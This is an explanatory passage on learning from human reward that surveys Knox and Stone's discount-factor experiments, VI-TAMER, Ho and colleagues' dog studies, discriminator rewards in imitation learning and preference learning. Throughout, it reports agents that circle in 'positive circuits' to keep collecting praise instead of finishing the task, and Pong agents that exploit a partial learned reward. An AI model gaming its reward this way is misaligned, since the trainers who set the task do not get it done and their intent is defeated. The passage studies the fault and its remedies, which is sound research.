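COACH can also credit actions taken well before the reward. It keeps a fading record of recent actions, called an eligibility trace, and applies each signal to all of them. On the TurtleBot, a signal of 1 or −1 had about a fifth of its full effect on an action from one second earlier. The trainer could also send a reward of 4, which faded so slowly that it reinforced a whole sequence of actions. This has part of the effect of a high discount factor, but the trainer decides how far back each reward reaches. TAMER's credit window was too short for this kind of training, which is one reason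 it failed to learn a behaviour that COACH learned.

The assumption that a trainer's reward is a fixed function of state and action is false. Giving more weight to recent signals lets Ĥ follow gradual changes in the trainer's standards, but a small reward can still count against a good action. Unlike COACH's policy, however, Ĥ is a separate prediction of human reward, so a designer can pass it to another learning algorithm or maximise it at a different discount factor. Knox (2012) did both in *Learning from human-generated reward* and concluded that there were more effective ways to learn from a trainer than TAMER.

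## Raising the discount factor in tasks that end at a goal

In a September 2012 paper, Knox and Stone combined TAMER's reward models with other learning algorithms to see what happens as the discount factor γ rises from 0 to 1 in episodic tasks where the agent has to reach a goal. At γ = 1, the usual setting for such tasks, agents that learned from human reward nearly always failed, even while collecting plenty of approval from the trainer.

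### Why praise can keep an agent from the goal

Knox and Stone's explanation starts from the fact that trainers give more reward than punishment. Most of the people who taught Sophie to bake gave more reward, and Knox and Stone found the same bias in their records of 27 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris and 19 who had trained them on mountain car. Total reward exceeded total punishment for 45 of these 46 trainers and equalled it for the other, who trained on mountain car. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave more reward than punishment.

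The explanation's other premise is that reaching the goal ends all reward, so an agent that does so gives up any praise it could have earned by continuing.

In most tasks, the agent can keep going without reaching the goal by walking in a circle, stepping back and forth, or pushing against a wall and staying in place. If a trainer's reward is mostly positive, at least one of these loops will probably earn more reward than punishment per repetition, making it a positive circuit. At γ = 1, repeating a positive circuit forever has an infinite return, so it beats any route that ends at the goal, whose return is finite however much the trainer gives for arriving. The policy with the highest return therefore never reaches the goal. Researchers who design shaping rewards had encountered such loops before, but Knox and Stone knew of no one who had connected them with human reward.

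A trainer can give mostly positive reward without creating a positive circuit. If she gives 1 for every step along a corridor towards the goal and −1 for every step away from it, an agent that walks straight to the goal receives only positive reward, but stepping back and forth adds up to 0. A positive circuit appears only when the punishment for leaving a place is smaller than the praise for returning to it.

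The argument also depends on the ending being desirable. Tetris ends in failure, when the blocks reach the top, so a far-sighted agent that expects praise for every good placement has an incentive to keep playing.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent stands next to the goal. Its trainer gives 5 when it enters the goal, −0.5 when it steps back, and 1 when it steps forward again to where it was. If the agent steps back and forward for ever, its return is

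−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²)

Each lap takes two steps and is worth γ − 0.5 when it begins. Each later lap counts γ² times as much as the one before, so summing the series gives (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²). Finishing at once is worth 5 at any discount factor.

| Discount factor | Return from looping for ever | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | Finish |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | Finish |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | Finish |
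| 0.95 | 4.6 | Finish |
| 0.99 | 24.6 | Loop |
| 1 | Infinite | Loop |

The two choices have equal value when 5γ² + γ − 5.5 = 0, which gives γ ≈ 0.954. A time limit doesn't remove the problem. One lap followed by the goal is worth −0.5 + γ + 5γ², which exceeds 5 when γ is above the same threshold, so an agent with time for only one lap will then take it before finishing.

The trainer could try to make the goal worth more than the loop by giving a larger reward for reaching it. At γ = 0.99, that reward would have to exceed 24.6. In Knox and Stone's experiments, each key press gave a reward of 1, so she would have to press the key 25 times for one step. At γ = 1, no reward would be large enough.

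Punishing the step back more severely requires a much smaller change. At γ = 0.99, raising the punishment from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the loop's return to about 4.5, and the agent finishes. But a real task contains many loops, and the trainer has to make every one of them worth less than finishing, including those the agent has not found yet. Knox and Stone suspected that this would be "severely unnatural" for people.

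### Old rewards at new discount factors

To test the argument, Knox and Stone used data from the 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on mountain car. They fitted a reward model to each person's last training run and froze it. Each frozen model then supplied the reward for a version of Sarsa(λ) that could also look up to three steps ahead.

The agents learned for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. An episode stopped at the goal or after 400 steps, so the worst possible performance was 400 steps in every episode. Knox and Stone judged each agent on its last 500 episodes.

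All 19 reward models led to the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. Yet with all 19 models, the agents collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. For 16 of the models, agents collected more reward at every discount factor that caused complete failure than at any that did not. The other three models deviated from this pattern by 15% or less.

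Knox and Stone watched five of the agents at γ = 1, and each went around roughly the same circuit until time ran out. At first, the agents at γ = 1 had reached the goal efficiently, some for much longer than others, but they then deteriorated quickly to the worst possible level. A designer who stopped the test early could have concluded that γ = 1 worked.

At γ = 1, looping is the best policy if a positive circuit exists, so poor learning does not explain the failures there. The results for γ between 0 and 1 are less certain. Knox and Stone acknowledge that another algorithm might have found policies with more reward.

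The results also don't show that γ = 0 is the best choice. When Knox and Stone later compared them with results from a continuing version of the task, γ = 0.7 had the best average performance. It beat γ = 0 by 8.4 steps per episode, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.246).

A larger weakness is that all 19 people had trained agents with γ = 0. Positive circuits do no harm to such agents, so the trainers had no reason to avoid them. A trainer who saw her agent begin to loop might change her rewards, and Knox and Stone strongly suspected that trainers do this. The advantage of the frozen models is that only γ changed from one test to the next, but they cannot show how people would train a far-sighted agent.

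### Training a far-sighted agent live

Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which people trained agents that were already using the discount factor under test. The task was a grid-world maze with 30 cells. The shortest path from start to goal took 19 steps, and the agent moved once every 0.8 seconds.

The learning algorithm, which Knox and Stone later named VI-TAMER, learns Ĥ as TAMER does while also running value iteration, a standard planning method that calculates how much future reward each cell leads to. Value iteration sets a cell's value to the highest available sum of predicted reward and γ times the next cell's value, and it repeats this for all 30 cells about 40 times per step. The agent also had a map of the maze from the start, so its behaviour could catch up with a change in the trainer's rewards within a few steps. A failure would therefore reflect the objective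 and not slow learning.

The trainers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They watched a video, steered the agent themselves for a while and had a practice session. Knox and Stone asked them to use reward and punishment to teach a green robot to find water as fast as possible. The trainers could choose their own way of rewarding, and were told that pressing a key faster made the feedback stronger. Training ended when the robot had reached the goal five times or had taken 300 steps, enough for 15 perfect runs.

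Knox and Stone recruited ten people for each of five discount factors and assigned them at random. After they removed faulty records and people who gave almost no feedback, 42 trainers remained. The counts of successful agents below follow from the group sizes and the p-values of their Fisher's exact tests. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the discount factor had no effect.

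| Discount factor | Trainers | Agents that reached the goal all five times | p-value, compared with γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | – |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 | 0.4444 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 0.0325 |
| 0.99 | 7 | – | – |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.0006 |

Knox and Stone report no test for γ = 0.99, but they describe a steady decline across the five groups. The failure at γ = 1 is far too large to attribute to chance. The evidence at 0.9 is weaker, since a strict correction for three comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.017. They found no reliable difference between 0 and 0.7, but with groups this small they could have missed a moderate one.

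The 2012 paper predicted that γ = 0 would generally work best. In their longer article, Knox and Stone broadened the prediction to low discount factors in general, which is closer to what the two experiments support.

### Trainers punished more, but seldom enough

Trainers usually give more reward than punishment, but this tendency did not hold at high discount factors. At γ = 0, all ten trainers gave more reward. At 0.7, Knox and Stone found that five of the eight gave more reward, two gave more punishment, and one gave equal amounts. At 0.99 and 1, most trainers gave more punishment. Over the whole experiment, 28 of the 42 trainers gave more reward.

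The figure of 45 trainers out of 46 applies only to fully myopic agents, which all 46 had trained. With far-sighted agents, the bias was weaker and sometimes reversed.

Knox and Stone found that, within each group, every agent that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than any of the other agents. The threshold separating the two sets fell as γ rose, which means that far-sighted agents failed at lower ratios. If trainers had simply been responding to good performance, the best agents would have had the highest ratios.

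Knox and Stone suggest that some trainers shifted towards punishment because of how their agents behaved. One person in the γ = 0.9 group wrote that pressing the reward key had little effect and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." A simpler possibility is that these trainers did not change their approach. An agent that loops takes more wrong steps, so a trainer who rewards right steps and punishes wrong ones will punish it more. The ratio alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

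After training, Knox and Stone searched each of the 42 reward models for positive circuits and found at least one in 35 of them, or 83.3%. A preview of the results in their longer article gives 86.6%, which does not match the count. About half of the trainers who gave mostly punishment still created a positive circuit. The seven trainers whose models had no positive circuits gave at least 1.6 times as much punishment as reward.

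None of those seven came from the γ = 0 group, so all ten people who trained a fully myopic agent had created positive circuits, but all ten agents reached the goal every time. The count of 35 is the number of agents that would loop at γ = 1. At lower discount factors, a positive circuit does no harm if finishing is worth more than looping, as in the worked example at γ = 0.9.

### Reward as a comment on the action

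In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), a group at Brown and Harvard universities, approached the same question from psychology by asking what kind of learner people have in mind when they reward and punish. People might expect the learner to try to collect rewards, or they might use a reward to tell it that its last action was correct and expect it to want to do the correct thing. The two kinds of learner can behave differently only if the reward-collecting one gives weight to future feedback (γ > 0). A positive circuit, or loop of praise, then misleads the learner that collects rewards but not the one that treats them as comments on its actions.

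In the task, a virtual dog lives on a grid of nine tiles. It starts in the bottom left corner and should follow a path up two tiles and right two tiles to enter a house in the top right corner. The other four tiles are garden, which the dog should stay out of. Participants responded to each move with a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (1).

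In the first experiment, 39 people judged all 24 possible moves, each made by a different dog. Ho and colleagues added up the feedback for a six-step loop that goes up, up and right along the path, down twice through the garden, and left to the starting tile. Giving 1 for every correct move and −1 for every incorrect one would total 2 for the loop, because leaving the garden is correct. The participants' average was 1.20, and 36 of the 39 gave the loop a positive total. Only one person's feedback fitted a learner that maximises reward.

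*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) gave a longer account. The researchers searched for loops of any shape and found that feedback from 38 of the 39 participants would have led a learner with γ = 0.99 to go round one. Most participants thought that dogs take the future into account, with 35 of the 39 saying that a dog would choose two scoldings followed by four praises over nothing at all.

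Most people's feedback followed one of two patterns. Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Sixteen rewarded almost any step onto the path, even a step away from the house, so a dog could keep earning praise by pacing up and down. To check whether the mixture of treats and words had confused people, Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 new participants. Half could give only physical rewards and punishments, and half could give only praise and scolding. Positive circuits were about equally common in the two groups, at 36 and 35 people out of 40.

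### Whether trainers correct the loops

Teaching one dog differs from judging 24 unrelated ones, and a good teacher might withdraw rewards once the learner no longer needs them. In a second experiment, Ho and colleagues had 37 people train a single dog for eight simulated days. The dog followed a script in which it improved, did the task perfectly on days six and seven, and walked the six-step loop on day eight. The loop's average total had fallen to 0.67, but 24 of the 37 people still gave it a positive total.

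In a follow-up with 41 people, Ho and colleagues let the dog perform perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. The average total was now 0.19, which was not distinguishable from 0. Trainers therefore taper their praise, as people had done with Cobot, but slowly: they were still rewarding each correct step on the path with about 0.43. They also began to taper while watching a dog that had learned the task, and a learner that finds the loop first may never reach that stage.

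In each of the last three experiments, 180 people taught real learning algorithms. Four of the six algorithms maximised reward. Two of these had a model of how moves led from tile to tile and could plan, and the other two learned by trial and error. The remaining two algorithms treated feedback as evidence about which policy the trainer wanted. They assigned a probability to each of up to 2,592 possible policies and updated these probabilities after each response. A full-strength reward multiplied the odds that an action was correct by e², or about 7.4, and a full-strength punishment divided them by the same number. These two algorithms gained nothing by going back to collect the same reward again.

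People taught all six algorithms to stay on the path, but participants whose learner treated feedback as evidence were far more likely to get it to the house. The reward-maximising learners tended to stay outside, where they could keep collecting praise for walking along the path. Participants did not cut those rewards in response, and in one experiment they gave slightly more to the planning algorithms, which were the best at exploiting them. The pattern held whether or not the algorithms took occasional random actions, and also when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to cross a room without muddying the carpet.

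Ho and colleagues had first checked in simulations that the task could be taught. Their simulated teacher rewarded the dog highly for entering the house from the path, punished it for entering the garden or walking backwards, and otherwise gave no feedback. All six algorithms learned the task from this teacher, so the failures came from the kind of feedback people gave. Algorithms that were better at maximising reward also tended to do worse, because weaker ones sometimes settled on the route to the house before they discovered a loop that earned more reward.

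These results need not conflict with the shift towards punishment in Knox and Stone's maze. Ho and colleagues looked at the reward for correct steps along the way, whereas Knox and Stone compared all reward with all punishment. A trainer can punish a looping agent more often and still praise the steps that make the loop worthwhile.

The dog experiments used a tiny grid, and participants were not told that the learner was a robot or a computer program. Knox and Stone's trainers believed they were teaching a robot, and most of them also created positive circuits, so the problem is unlikely to come from one interface or one kind of learner. The experiments also suggest why γ = 0 suits human reward. A fully myopic agent picks the action with the highest predicted human reward, which is close to how people seem to want their feedback understood.

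### Giving only negative reward

Since praise causes the loops, a designer might try to keep γ high and remove the praise. If every reward is negative, each trip round a loop lowers the agent's total reward, and the agent can stop receiving negative reward only by reaching the goal.

People could learn to train this way, or the designer could subtract a constant from all their rewards. In the worked example, subtracting 1 changes the reward to 4 for finishing, −1.5 for the step back and 0 for the step forward. The loop then has a negative return at every discount factor, so the agent finishes, even though making every reward negative would require subtracting more than 5.

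If the trainer has to supply the negative reward herself, she must punish correct steps too, but less than incorrect ones. She also cannot ignore any part of the task, because an agent that gets 0 for standing in a corner will stay there rather than take a route that brings negative reward at every step. Knox and Stone call giving only negative reward simple but counterintuitive, and they did not ask trainers to do it.

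Their stronger reason for rejecting it was that it makes every ending attractive. Suppose a maze has a pit three steps from the start and a goal ten steps away, each step costs 1, and reaching either the pit or the goal ends the episode. At γ = 1, falling into the pit is worth −3 and reaching the goal is worth −10, so the agent heads for the pit in every episode. To prevent this, the trainer has to make the step into the pit cost more than 8. If the goal were 50 steps away, that step would have to cost more than 48. The trainer can no longer set the punishment according to how bad the fall is, because the punishment has to grow with the length of the route to the goal.

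Knox and Stone later put a pit of this kind into their grid world, closer to the start than the goal was. Sixteen people trained a VI-TAMER agent with γ = 0.99 in the episodic version. Agents that received a larger share of punishment still tended to do better, but this relationship could be due to chance (p = 0.0994).

Negative reward thus solves the problem only when the designer knows in advance that every ending is a goal. Otherwise, it prevents the trainer from deciding which endings are good, which is part of what she is supposed to teach. For example, someone who wants a robot to reach the kitchen without falling down the stairs needs to be able to teach it that only reaching the kitchen is a success.

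The designer could instead leave the trainer's rewards unchanged and assign a value to the ending. Knox and Stone mention treating an absorbing state as if it gave a positive reward at every later step. In the worked example at γ = 0.99, about 0.2 per step would be enough to make finishing better than looping. A fixed reward has a similar flaw, though, because the pit would give it too, and the designer would have to guess how much reward each trainer would give. Knox and Stone did not test fixed rewards. They instead sent the agent back to the start after it reached the goal and let it keep receiving reward, so that the value of finishing would depend on the trainer's own rewards.

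## Making the task continue after the goal

In this remedy for positive circuits, which Knox and Stone published in 2013, reaching the goal leads back to the start, so finishing no longer ends reward. This changes only the agent's calculations. The trainer sees no difference, because the robot in the maze always went back to the start after finding the water. Knox and Stone say the designer can be seen as tricking the agent into experiencing an episodic task as a continuing one.

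### What reaching the goal is worth

In an episodic task, the Q-value of the step into the goal is the predicted human reward for that step and nothing more. In the continuing version it is

Q(s, a) = Ĥ(s, a) + γV(start)

where V(start) is the return the agent expects from the start state. Knox and Stone point out that this is equivalent to giving the absorbing state a reward worth exactly that much.

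In the earlier example, the agent next to the goal earns 5 for entering it, −0.5 for stepping back and 1 for stepping forward again. If the start state is two steps from where the agent stands, and the trainer gives 1 for each of those steps, a circuit through the goal now takes three steps and earns 5, 1 and 1. Repeating this circuit forever gives a return of (5 + γ + γ²)/(1 − γ³). The return from stepping back and forth is unchanged.

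| Discount factor | Finishing, episodic | Finishing, continuing | Stepping back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 9.4 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 24.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 235 | 24.6 |

At γ = 0.99, the agent in the episodic task steps back and forth, and the agent in the continuing task finishes.

Continuing the task after the goal leaves the positive circuit in place but makes the route through the goal a circuit too. At high discount factors, the agent picks the circuit with more reward per step. Here the route through the goal gives 7/3 per step and the other circuit gives 0.25, so the agent goes to the goal. But the agent doesn't always choose the goal. Suppose the full route is 19 steps long, and the trainer gives 3 for entering the goal, 1 for the step before it and nothing for the rest. At γ = 0.99, finishing is then worth about 22.1, and the agent goes back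 to its loop. If the trainer also gives 1 for each of the other 17 steps, finishing is worth more than 110. Praising every correct step therefore leads agents to the goal in the continuing task, although it kept them from the goal in the episodic one.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose a generous trainer gives a constant c more reward at every step than a strict one. In a continuing task, this adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so the best policy stays the same. In an episodic task, an agent that finishes after T steps receives the constant only T times, which adds c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) to its return, so it gains more the longer it takes to finish.

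The table shows what happens in the example at γ = 0.9 when the trainer adds 1 to every reward.

| | Episodic, original | Episodic, plus 1 | Continuing, original | Continuing, plus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing | 5 | 6 | 24.8 | 34.8 |
| Stepping back and forth | 2.1 | 12.1 | 2.1 | 12.1 |
| Better choice | Finish | Loop | Finish | Finish |

For the same reason, the pit no longer makes purely negative reward dangerous. In a continuing task, adding 1 to every reward doesn't change the best policy, because only the differences between rewards matter. A reward of -1 at every step is therefore equivalent to a reward of 0. The trainer only has to reward the goal slightly more than an ordinary step and the pit slightly less, however far away the goal is.

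Real trainers praise some steps more than others instead of adding the same constant to every reward, and this uneven bias can still create a loop that earns more reward than the goal. Knox and Stone are suitably cautious in their longer article, writing that the positivity of human reward "may not present the same problem" in continuing tasks.

### How VI-TAMER works

To test the remedy, Knox and Stone again used VI-TAMER, which runs four processes at the same time.

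One process listens for key presses and divides each reward among the robot's recent steps, as in TAMER. Another updates Ĥ. Once a step is too old to receive more credit, the program uses that step's total as a training example. In the maze, it did this even when the total was 0, so Ĥ moved towards 0 when the trainer gave no reward, which did not happen in the original TAMER.

Value iteration runs continuously alongside these, using the latest Ĥ as the reward function. For each state it calculates

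V(s) ← max over a of [Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)]

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. (If actions had uncertain results, the program would average over the possible next states.) It sweeps through all 30 cells every 20 milliseconds. With about 40 sweeps before each move and four actions per cell, that comes to 4,800 evaluations per step.

The last process moves the robot. At each time step, it chooses the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′), using the latest values from the sweeps.

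Suppose the trainer rewards the robot for entering the goal, 19 steps from the start. The first sweep raises the value of the cell next to the goal. Each later sweep spreads the change back at least one more cell, so it reaches the start within 19 sweeps, or about 0.4 seconds. In the continuing version, the start's higher value then makes entering the goal more valuable, and this increase also spreads back to the start. The values never settle completely, because Ĥ keeps changing.

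VI-TAMER works only with a complete map of the task and few enough states to sweep through them all many times a second.

### Training at five discount factors

Knox and Stone repeated their maze experiment, this time sending the robot back to the start whenever it reached the goal. They recruited 25 new people for each of the same five discount factors, and 20 to 23 per group remained after they removed unusable records. Training now ended when the robot had reached the goal ten times or taken 450 steps. To compare the results with the episodic experiment, they counted an agent as fully successful if it reached the goal five times within the first 300 steps.

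Success was similar at every discount factor below 1. The highest rate was 19 of 23 agents at γ = 0.99, compared with 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9 and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. Knox and Stone expected the drop at γ = 1, because returns in a continuing task can be infinite without discounting. But the difference between γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 fell just short of significance (p = 0.0574), and no other difference between groups was significant. With groups of this size, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

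In the episodic version, success had fallen steeply as γ rose. The two experiments had different participants, but this probably doesn't explain the improvement at high discount factors, because fully myopic agents, which the change could not affect, did slightly worse the second time. Knox and Stone attribute that decline to chance or to a less capable group of trainers.

In the continuing maze, praise was also no longer associated with failure. At discount factors (γ) of 0.9 and below, agents that received higher ratios of positive to negative reward tended to do better, as one would expect if trainers praise good work. Among fully successful agents with γ below 1, the ratio no longer fell as γ rose.

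Knox and Stone describe the γ = 0.99 group as the first known case of people successfully training a non-myopic agent with live reward. Pilarski and colleagues' prosthesis controller had the same discount factor, but its shorter time steps made it myopic when measured in seconds. In the maze, a reward one minute away kept about 47% of its value.

### Whether the agents had learned the goal

If every discount factor below 1 works equally well, a designer might as well choose γ = 0, which is simpler. A higher γ is worth using only if the agent learns the purpose of the task as well as the route. A high γ makes this possible but does not guarantee it.

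Knox and Stone therefore tested the successful agents after training to find out what they had learned besides the route. In one test, they placed each agent in ten cells off the shortest path and gave it 100 steps to reach the goal. The agent might never have visited some of these cells, so the trainer might never have rewarded it there. Agents with higher discount factors reached the goal more often. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached it from all ten cells.

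Knox and Stone acknowledge that this result has a confound. Agents with different discount factors may have entered the test cells at different rates during training. If far-sighted agents explored more, their trainers would have had more chances to teach them what to do in those cells.

In the other test, Knox and Stone blocked the shortest path two cells below the goal, which changed the right policy but not the purpose of the task. They also set the predicted reward for the two moves into the blocked cell to 0, because the agent had no information about how the trainer would now judge them.

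| Discount factor | Successful agents tested | Reached the goal around the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | – | 0 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 |

The difference in results between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9 has a p-value of about 0.02, calculated from these counts. The obstacle test is better evidence than the test from unfamiliar cells, because an agent that had only memorised the route would probably not take a detour. Still, 10 of the 19 agents at γ = 0.99 failed the obstacle test, so a high discount factor made learning about the goal possible but not reliable.

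Knox and Stone say these results raise the "tantalizing prospect" of an agent that finds a far better policy than its trainer had in mind. The maze task could not show this, because the trainers had steered the robot to the water themselves before training began.

### When the agent updates mostly nearby states

Most practical tasks have far more states than a 30-cell maze, so an agent cannot update every state even once between actions and has to choose which values to update. Common algorithms, including Q-learning, Sarsa(λ) and tree search, mostly update states near the agent's current position, a tendency Knox and Stone call local bias.

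They built a second algorithm, aVI-TAMER, to study its effects. It learns Ĥ in the same way but replaces the sweeps with planning from the agent's current position. It simulates sequences of up to 40 moves and updates the values along each one. It chooses the moves using Upper Confidence Trees, which balances promising moves against those it has seldom tried. This method had worked well in games with enormous numbers of positions, such as Go.

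All agents in the new experiment used γ = 0.99. In the continuing maze, 22 people trained agents that used full sweeps, and 19 people trained agents that used local updates.

| Steps before the agent first reached the goal | Full sweeps | Local updates |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 70 | 250 |
| Mean | 93 | 272 |

The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Agents with local updates were also less likely to reach the goal ten times (p = 0.0001).

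Knox and Stone's explanation again involves positive reward. All values start at 0. Because most of the trainer's reward is positive, each update tends to raise a state's value, and the states near the agent get most of the updates. These states come to look better than distant ones, whose values are still 0, so the agent stays near them and keeps updating them. It never takes the steps near the goal, so the trainer can't reward those steps, and the agent can't learn the rewards that could lead it to the goal.

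The algorithm with local updates also made fewer updates per step, a median of 589 compared with 4,800. Knox and Stone doubt that this mattered much, because with four possible moves at each point, four times as many updates would extend the full search by less than one move. They also replayed four training records through both algorithms with much more computing time. Even with 1,000 imagined sequences per step, local updates often left cells far from the robot's path at their original value of 0.

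One fix is to start with high values, so that unvisited states look attractive. The 2013 paper rejected this for complex tasks because the agent would have to try nearly everything before settling on a behavior, often against the trainer's wishes, and would seem unable to learn. Ĥ also changes during training. If the program resets the values to a high level after each change, it loses what it has learned, but if it sets them high only once, the effect soon wears off. In the longer article, Knox and Stone are more open to the idea, suggesting that mild optimism about Ĥ, or starting it at an estimate of the average reward, might work, but they did not test either.

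Making the task continuing didn't clearly help agents with local updates. Another 18 people trained such agents in the episodic maze, and the results were about the same as in the continuing maze on all three measures (p > 0.49). Of the agents that completed an early trip in the minimum number of steps, 4 of 11 later got worse in the continuing maze, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic one. This is the only hint of a benefit, and it could be due to chance (p = 0.0923).

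### Mountain car without an ending

The results were more encouraging in mountain car. Knox and Stone repeated their earlier test with the same 19 frozen reward models and the same version of Sarsa(λ), which also has local bias, but sent the car back to the start when it reached the top of the hill. The agents did better than in the episodic version at every discount factor from 0.3 up. The improvement was 4.7 steps per episode at γ = 0.3 and 153.3 steps at γ = 0.99, with episodes capped at 400 steps.

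The remedy may have helped here because the reward models came from people whose agents had already reached the goal many times, so Ĥ covered the whole route from the beginning. An agent in live training starts without such a model. The car also took occasional random actions, which could carry it out of a loop.

Continuing the task reduced the harm from a high discount factor γ, but low values still worked better. Performance fell steadily as γ rose above 0.7 and was especially bad above 0.9.

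### Adding a pit to the maze

The last user study used the maze with a pit. In the continuing version, falling into the pit also sent the robot back to the start, so only the trainer's reward distinguished failure from success. Knox and Stone again used γ = 0.99, and 14 to 16 people trained each combination of algorithm and task.

The table shows p-values for three measures of success: whether the agent reached the goal at least ten times, how many trips it finished, and how soon it first reached the goal.

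| Comparison | Which did better | Ten goals | Trips finished | First goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sweeps: continuing or episodic | Continuing | < 0.0001 | 0.0022 | 0.0128 |
| Continuing task: full sweeps or local updates | Full sweeps | 0.2635 | 0.0574 | 0.0257 |
| Episodic task: full sweeps or local updates | Local updates | 0.0365 | 0.0615 | 0.5222 |
| Local updates: continuing or episodic | No reliable difference | 0.4401 | 0.5823 | 0.4593 |

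In a task that can end in failure, the remedy clearly worked with full sweeps but again made no reliable difference with local updates. Knox and Stone had predicted that the pit would increase the advantage of the continuing version, because trainers could no longer succeed in the episodic version by giving only punishment. The advantage did not increase for agents with local updates.

In the episodic task, the weaker planner did better than the stronger one. Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planner was less likely to find the positive circuits that keep an agent from the goal. Ho and colleagues saw the same pattern with their virtual dogs. A designer who improves the planner without fixing the objective may make the agent worse at the task.

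### Knox and Stone's advice

Knox and Stone conclude that if a trainer might want to teach a task with a goal, the agent should either learn myopically or experience the task as continuing. They expect that a trainer might want to teach such a task in any environment that allows many different tasks.

They recommended myopic learning for applications at the time. An agent in a complex task would probably have to favour nearby states, and they had found no algorithm with local bias that learned reliably at a high discount factor. For research, they recommended high discount factors, where they expected the greatest future gains. They warned that changing the interface, instructions or task might change the results.

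The advice to stay myopic has stronger support. Agents with γ = 0 did well in both versions of the maze, and low discount factors worked best in mountain car. The support for high discount factors comes mainly from the tests of unfamiliar cells and the new obstacle, in one small maze that the agent could plan through almost perfectly.

### Episode endings in imitation learning

The same fault has since appeared in systems where no human gives the reward. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. A classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a given step came from the expert rather than the agent, and the agent earns more reward the more its steps look like the expert's. A common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that an agent with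 this reward may prefer circling near the expert's path to finishing the task.

Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. The agent could instead return from the second state to the first and repeat the approach before finishing. In this case, a fully trained discriminator gives a reward of about 0.30 for the first step, 0.48 for the step into the goal, and almost 0 for the step back. At γ = 0.99, the discounted return is about 0.77 for the expert's route and about 1.06 for the route that repeats the approach once. With these rewards, the expert's route has the higher return only if γ is below about 0.73.

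Another common reward, log D, is never positive and creates the opposite problem. An agent that should stay upright for as long as possible can escape the negative reward by falling over.

Kostrikov and colleagues dealt with both problems by having the discriminator learn a reward for the absorbing state. They added a marker for the end of an episode, so the discriminator can compare the expert's endings with the agent's. If r(end) is the learned reward, ending the episode adds γr(end)/(1 − γ) to the last step's reward. The program could add this amount directly, but learning was more stable when the agent estimated it step by step, like any other value.

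They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. People wearing virtual reality headsets supplied 600 demonstrations. The agent failed completely with the always-positive reward and no special treatment of endings, but it soon imitated the demonstrators when the absorbing state had a learned reward.

Kostrikov and colleagues separately tested how much a biased reward can achieve by itself. They gave a simulated hopping robot an untrained discriminator that always set D to 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward. The robot had no demonstrations, yet it reached about a third of the expert's score because the hopping task rewards survival. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned anything from the expert.

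Later systems have set the value of an ending by hand. *RAPID* (2025), a method for training drones to navigate by camera, assigns 0 to the expert's endings and −2/(1 − γ) to the learner's. At γ = 0.99, the learner's value would be −200, the discounted total of receiving −2 at every step forever.

The simplest fix is to subtract the largest possible reward from every reward, so that none is positive. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, where they improved a large pretrained robot model with a reward learned from demonstrations. They warn that positive rewards encourage an agent to "stay alive" and never complete the task. Knox and Stone rejected this all-negative scheme for human trainers, but it suits these simulated manipulation tasks because only success leads to an absorbing state, so the agent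 can't escape the negative rewards by failing. The improved model succeeded at least 90% of the time on five of six tasks, although the comparison with other methods doesn't isolate the effect of shifting the rewards.

### Episode endings in learning from preferences and interventions

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained agents at high discount factors by removing episode endings from what the agents experienced. People compared pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds, and a program learned a reward function from their choices. The agents maximised this learned reward, with γ = 0.995 for simulated robots and γ = 0.99 for Atari games. Atari games still restarted when they ended, but the agent received no end signal, so it experienced one continuous episode. For the robots, the researchers replaced rules such as ending the episode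 when the robot fell over with a penalty that the agent had to learn.

The stated reason for the change was to make human feedback the agent's only source of information about the task, rather than to address positive circuits. An episode that stops when the robot falls over reveals that falling is bad. The change also protects against a weakness of the method. Adding a constant to every predicted reward raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so comparing them can't show whether rewards should be mostly positive or mostly negative. That arbitrary constant could determine whether the agent stalls or quits early in an episodic task, but it has no effect on the best policy in a continuing task.

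Agents could still get stuck in loops. In Pong, a reward function trained only on clips from the beginning of training captured just part of the game. Agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent learns.

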